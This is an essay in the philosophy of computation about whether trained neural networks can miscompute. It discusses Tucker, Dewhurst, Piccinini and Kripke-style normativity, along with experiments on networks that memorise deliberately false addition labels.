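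### A part's role in the whole

The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a notion of function that doesn't depend on a system's history. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, explains a version of it with the heart, which pumps blood and makes a noise. Only pumping is a function, because only pumping is needed to explain what the circulatory system does. Functions in this sense are facts about how a system works now, and ablations are a good way to find them. If removing a group of neurons destroys a network's ability to add, those neurons have a role in its adding.

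This source lies in the circuit, but it does not supply a standard. Tucker calls such functions purely descriptive because they concern how the parts actually work together, not how they should. If a network gives some wrong answers, the neurons responsible help explain those answers, just as the clocks help explain the right ones. The neurons behind the wrong answers count as interference only if the ability being explained is addition. Someone explaining the network's whole table of outputs would list both groups as contributors.

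The rest of a system can still set a standard for one of its parts. Tucker imagines a component of an organism that must compute a certain function for the organism to thrive, but computes a different one after a brain lesion. In the addition network, the last table of weights can identify the sum only if the neurons supply suitable waves, so a neuron whose output offset was far from the right value would fail by that standard. But this standard assumes that the whole network should find the sum, and that assumption still needs a justification.

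### What users want

Users often have purposes that no designer foresaw. Buda and colleagues give the example of Tatsuo Horiuchi, who didn't want to pay for graphics software and made digital paintings with Excel's line and fill tools. They argue that an unforeseen use isn't automatically an error. They define a *pragmatic miscomputation* as one that occurs only when a system allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids. Specifications also change as designers respond to what people do. Excel's developers, for example, later released improved drawing tools.

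Some philosophers go further and make the observer's perspective part of what it is for a physical system to compute. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, attributes this view to Paul Schweizer and Joe Dewhurst. He says that a theory of computation should, among other things, distinguish correct computation from miscomputation. An observer's purpose can supply that distinction, but two people with different purposes will draw it in different places without either misunderstanding the machine.

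Tucker reports a condition from Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher of computation, that use or intention can give a system the function of computing something only if the system, or at least a properly working member of its kind, can compute it. For example, people can make a rock a paperweight, but they can't give it the function of running the game Minecraft.

Whether a trained network can have addition as its function depends on which "kind" it is treated as belonging to, and its weights don't determine that. The toy network with 20 wrong answers can't itself compute addition on every question. If its kind is all networks with the same design and training data, and others of that kind add perfectly, then addition can be its function and the 20 answers can be failures. If its kind is only networks with exactly its weights, no member can add perfectly, and on a strict reading of Piccinini's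 condition, addition can't be its function.

### Can a machine compute wrongly?

Philosophers of computation discuss these questions under the heading of *miscomputation*. Piccinini (2015), in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, starts from a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor that caused errors in some divisions and led to a costly recall. A table on the chip had missing entries, so an affected processor gave the same wrong results every time, much as a trained network does. Piccinini argues that a theory of computation must account for such cases. He counts some miscomputations as malfunctions of the system and others as the result of mistakes by designers, programmers or users.

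Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, which come from its design. In 2013 Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero refined this into a longer list, which Buda and colleagues summarise as follows: *mistakes* are conceptual errors, such as misunderstanding what a client wants; *failures* are material errors, such as a badly formulated specification; *slips* are errors in the syntax or meaning of the code; and *operational malfunctions* are hardware faults while a program runs. All of these except operational malfunctions trace back to people rather than the machine.

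Dewhurst argued in 2014 that errors by designers and programmers are not miscomputations, because a working machine carries out whatever instructions it has. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst 2020) extends the argument to hardware faults, which he had previously accepted as miscomputations. Suppose a gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high, then changes physically so that one high input is enough. It now computes "or" instead of "and". Dewhurst accepts that the component has malfunctioned, but says that "qua computation" it has "done nothing wrong", because it still follows the rule that its physical structure embodies.

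Tucker draws a different conclusion from much the same facts. He defines miscomputing as computing one function when one should have computed another. A machine with a dead battery doesn't miscompute, because it computes nothing. In his account, a system's internal organization alone determines which function it computes, but which function it should compute depends at least partly on something external, such as a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or a role in a larger system. The altered gate computes "or" but should compute "and", so it miscomputes.

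Dewhurst and Tucker disagree mainly about how to use the word "computation". Dewhurst accepts that mismatches of the kind Tucker describes explain what people usually call miscomputations, but he would use "computation" only for what the system actually does. Both would say that the toy network computes the function it implements, and that any standard by which 109 is wrong comes from something other than that function.

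Fresco and Shagrir (2026), in *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, pose a dilemma for theories that build a norm into computation itself. If the norm is to compute one specific function, a system that departs from it isn't computing at all. If the norm is to compute some function or other, any system that computes a function complies with it, so in neither case can a system compute wrongly. Tucker's account seems to escape the dilemma because it allows a system to compute without complying with any norm, but on this account the mechanism alone never makes its own output wrong.

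Trained networks don't fit neatly into the older categories. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) hold in *On malfunctioning software* that software, unlike most other artefacts, can't fail to do what it is supposed to do, though it can have unintended side effects. This is plausible when programmers have written down what the software does, since any failure is then theirs, but nobody wrote the weights of the addition network. Buda and colleagues accordingly argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, and that one should consider it together with its training data and training program. They add a category, the *error of prediction*, for outputs that differ from the true value. Such errors can occur without a hardware fault or a human mistake, because a model learns only an approximation of its target from examples. But the model doesn't contain the true value either.

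### Networks trained on false labels

The possible standards usually agree, because designers label their training data with the answers they want. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made the standards disagree. They trained a network with 500 neurons to add modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible questions. For 35% of these training questions, about 1,650, they replaced the right answer with a random one, which would still be right by chance in about 17 cases. For example, the right answer to 68 + 57 is 28, but the question might be labelled 71.

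The network learned both the rule and the exceptions. Without weight decay, it answered close to 100% of the unseen questions correctly and also reproduced close to 100% of its training labels, including the false ones. So if 68 + 57 was one of the mislabelled questions, the network would almost certainly output 71. Swaroop's network with 30% wrong labels memorized its training data but did not learn to add new pairs. Doshi and colleagues found the same result when there was too little training data or too many of the labels were false.

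Their network has a simple design that makes the two abilities easy to tell apart. Each neuron squares its total input. If its input weights are cosines with offsets φ and ψ, the square contains the product that addition needs:

2 cos(*wa* + φ) cos(*wb* + ψ) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + φ + ψ) + cos(*w*(*a* − *b*) + φ − ψ).

The output weight for answer *c* is cos(*wc* + φ + ψ). Multiplying it by the first term on the right gives ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the clock score, plus a wave that still depends on the offsets. Across many neurons with random offsets, the clock scores add up and the other terms tend to cancel.

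Neurons that work in this way have regular waves for weights, while memorizing neurons have irregular weights. Doshi and colleagues measured the difference with the *inverse participation ratio*. They broke each list of weights into waves of strength *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and calculated

Σ *s*⁴ / (Σ *s*²)².

This value is 1 if all the strength is in one wave and 1/97 if it is spread evenly over 97 waves. Each neuron's average over its three lists of weights fell into one of two clusters, one high and one low.

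To test what the clusters did, Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, accuracy on the false labels fell steadily, while accuracy on the correctly labelled and unseen questions stayed high. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, the network lost its ability to add but kept the false answers. This is good evidence for two separable mechanisms, but it doesn't favour either as the network's real function, because each order of removal leaves a network that still does one of the two things.

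Weight decay changed the balance between the mechanisms. The next table shows the results for the same proportion of false labels.

| Strength of weight decay | Right answers to unseen questions | False labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all | nearly all |
| 5 | nearly all | some |
| 15 | nearly all | almost none |
| 20 | about as many as by guessing | about as many as by guessing |

With weight decay at a strength of 15, the network gave the true sums even for questions whose labels were false, so it matched only about 65% of its training labels. At 20 it did the same for a while, but then its weights shrank until it could do nothing. Batch normalization had a similar effect to moderate weight decay, but it left the memorizing neurons in place and reduced their output.

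Measured against the labels, the network without weight decay is almost perfect on its training questions, while the network with a weight decay strength of 15 gets more than 1,600 of them wrong. The ranking reverses if addition is the standard. Doshi and colleagues judge by addition, since they call the false labels "corrupted" and say that the second network "corrects" them.

A standard based on selection is more complicated. In the network without weight decay, the memorizing neurons exist because they lowered the loss, and so do the clocks. On a theory like Millikan's, the neurons' function is to produce the false labels, and a network that outputs 71 is working properly. With strong weight decay, training on the same labels produced a network that does not reproduce them, because training also favoured small weights. What training selected for therefore depends on more than the labels.

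The designers' intention is also less clear than usual. Doshi and colleagues wanted a network that adds, but they also wanted to see whether it would memorize the false labels, and the experiment would have been less interesting if it had not. A malicious person who had slipped the same labels into someone else's data would have wanted only 71. An auditor checking which training data the network had retained would also count 71 as the right response. Dewhurst makes a similar point about computer viruses, which count as malfunctions relative to the infected machine but work perfectly relative to their author's aims. Tucker says in a footnote that a device may miscompute relative to one set of norms and not another.

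*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which language models learn to add four-digit numbers from data with a small share of false labels. Each false label differs from the true sum in every digit, so a memorized answer cannot be mistaken for a small arithmetic error. For example, 1,234 + 5,678 is 6,912, so 3,405 could be a false label but 6,902 could not. A model that produces 3,405 has retrieved the label rather than forgotten to carry. This establishes how the answer arose, but not whether the model should have retrieved the label.

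### Sorting answers and prescribing them

In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, the training labels fail Kripke's extensionality condition because they determine which answers are correct for only half of the questions. The intention to have the network add modulo 97 and a user's wish for such sums both meet the condition, because addition modulo 97 determines the correct answers to all 9,409 questions. For a circuit, then, the facts that most clearly meet the condition are facts about what people intend or want.

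Philosophers disagree about whether a standard must do more than sort correct outputs from incorrect ones. *The Normativity of Meaning*, a draft survey, notes that philosophers have used the slogan "meaning is normative" for several distinct claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes norms that determine what something means from norms that follow from its having a meaning. A designer's decision that a network should add would be a norm of the first kind. On the common reading, Kripke's normativity condition concerns the second kind, since it holds that someone who means addition by "plus" ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57.

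Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that any such "ought" follows from meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept, as almost everyone does, that a meaningful word has conditions of correct use. But a liar who says that 68 + 57 is 124 uses "plus" with its ordinary meaning, and any duty the liar breaks seems to be one of honesty. Boghossian included a prescriptive requirement in his 1989 account of Kripke's challenge, but joined the critics in 2005.

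If they are right, calling 71 incorrect means only that addition gives a different answer. A researcher can say this about Doshi and colleagues' network without suggesting that the network had any obligation. Something still has to determine which function is the standard, because the answers can also be judged by the function the network implements, and by that function 71 is correct. But theories such as Millikan's become more promising, since they would need only to identify the right function, not to show how a history of selection could create obligations.

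Daniel Whiting defends the prescriptive view. On his version, meaning permits people to apply a word correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, though other considerations can override both. An addition network can't consider what to do, so it is hard to see how it could have permissions or obligations. The obligations fall on people instead; for example, an accountant who needs the sum ought not to write down 71. On this view, a researcher who says that the network made a mistake is speaking loosely, even if the designers' intention is clear.

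Claudine Verheggen takes a weaker position than Whiting. She holds that facts about meaning essentially have implications of the form "if you want this, do that", whereas natural facts have them only by accident. For example, a bridge's weight limit has implications for what a lorry driver should do only because the driver happens to want to cross. Facts about a circuit seem similar, since they matter in one way to someone who wants sums and in another to the auditor who wants the training labels, and neither purpose is essential to them.

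Other readers of Kripke emphasise guidance. Martin Kusch, for instance, takes the condition to require a mental state that instructs the speaker and that the speaker can cite as a justification. Dewhurst denies that anything like this is true of computers, whose components respond to causes and don't choose to obey a rule. When a reader asked how miscomputation differs from Kripke's problem, Piccinini replied that many philosophers consider the two kinds of rule-following radically different, but he thought the connection worth exploring.

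Hannah Ginsborg takes a position between the two sides by proposing a kind of normativity more basic than rules. A child learning to count in twos may say "42" after "40" and feel that this is the fitting way to go on, without being able to state any rule. For Ginsborg, that sense of fit is part of what separates the child from a device that merely produces the same numbers. Doshi and colleagues' network produces 28 or 71 and has no further response to its answer, so it lacks even this minimal standard. A language model that writes a sum and then replaces it with another comes closer. But it might make the change only because people correct themselves in its training text, so the correction alone doesn't show whether the model has any sense that the new answer fits.
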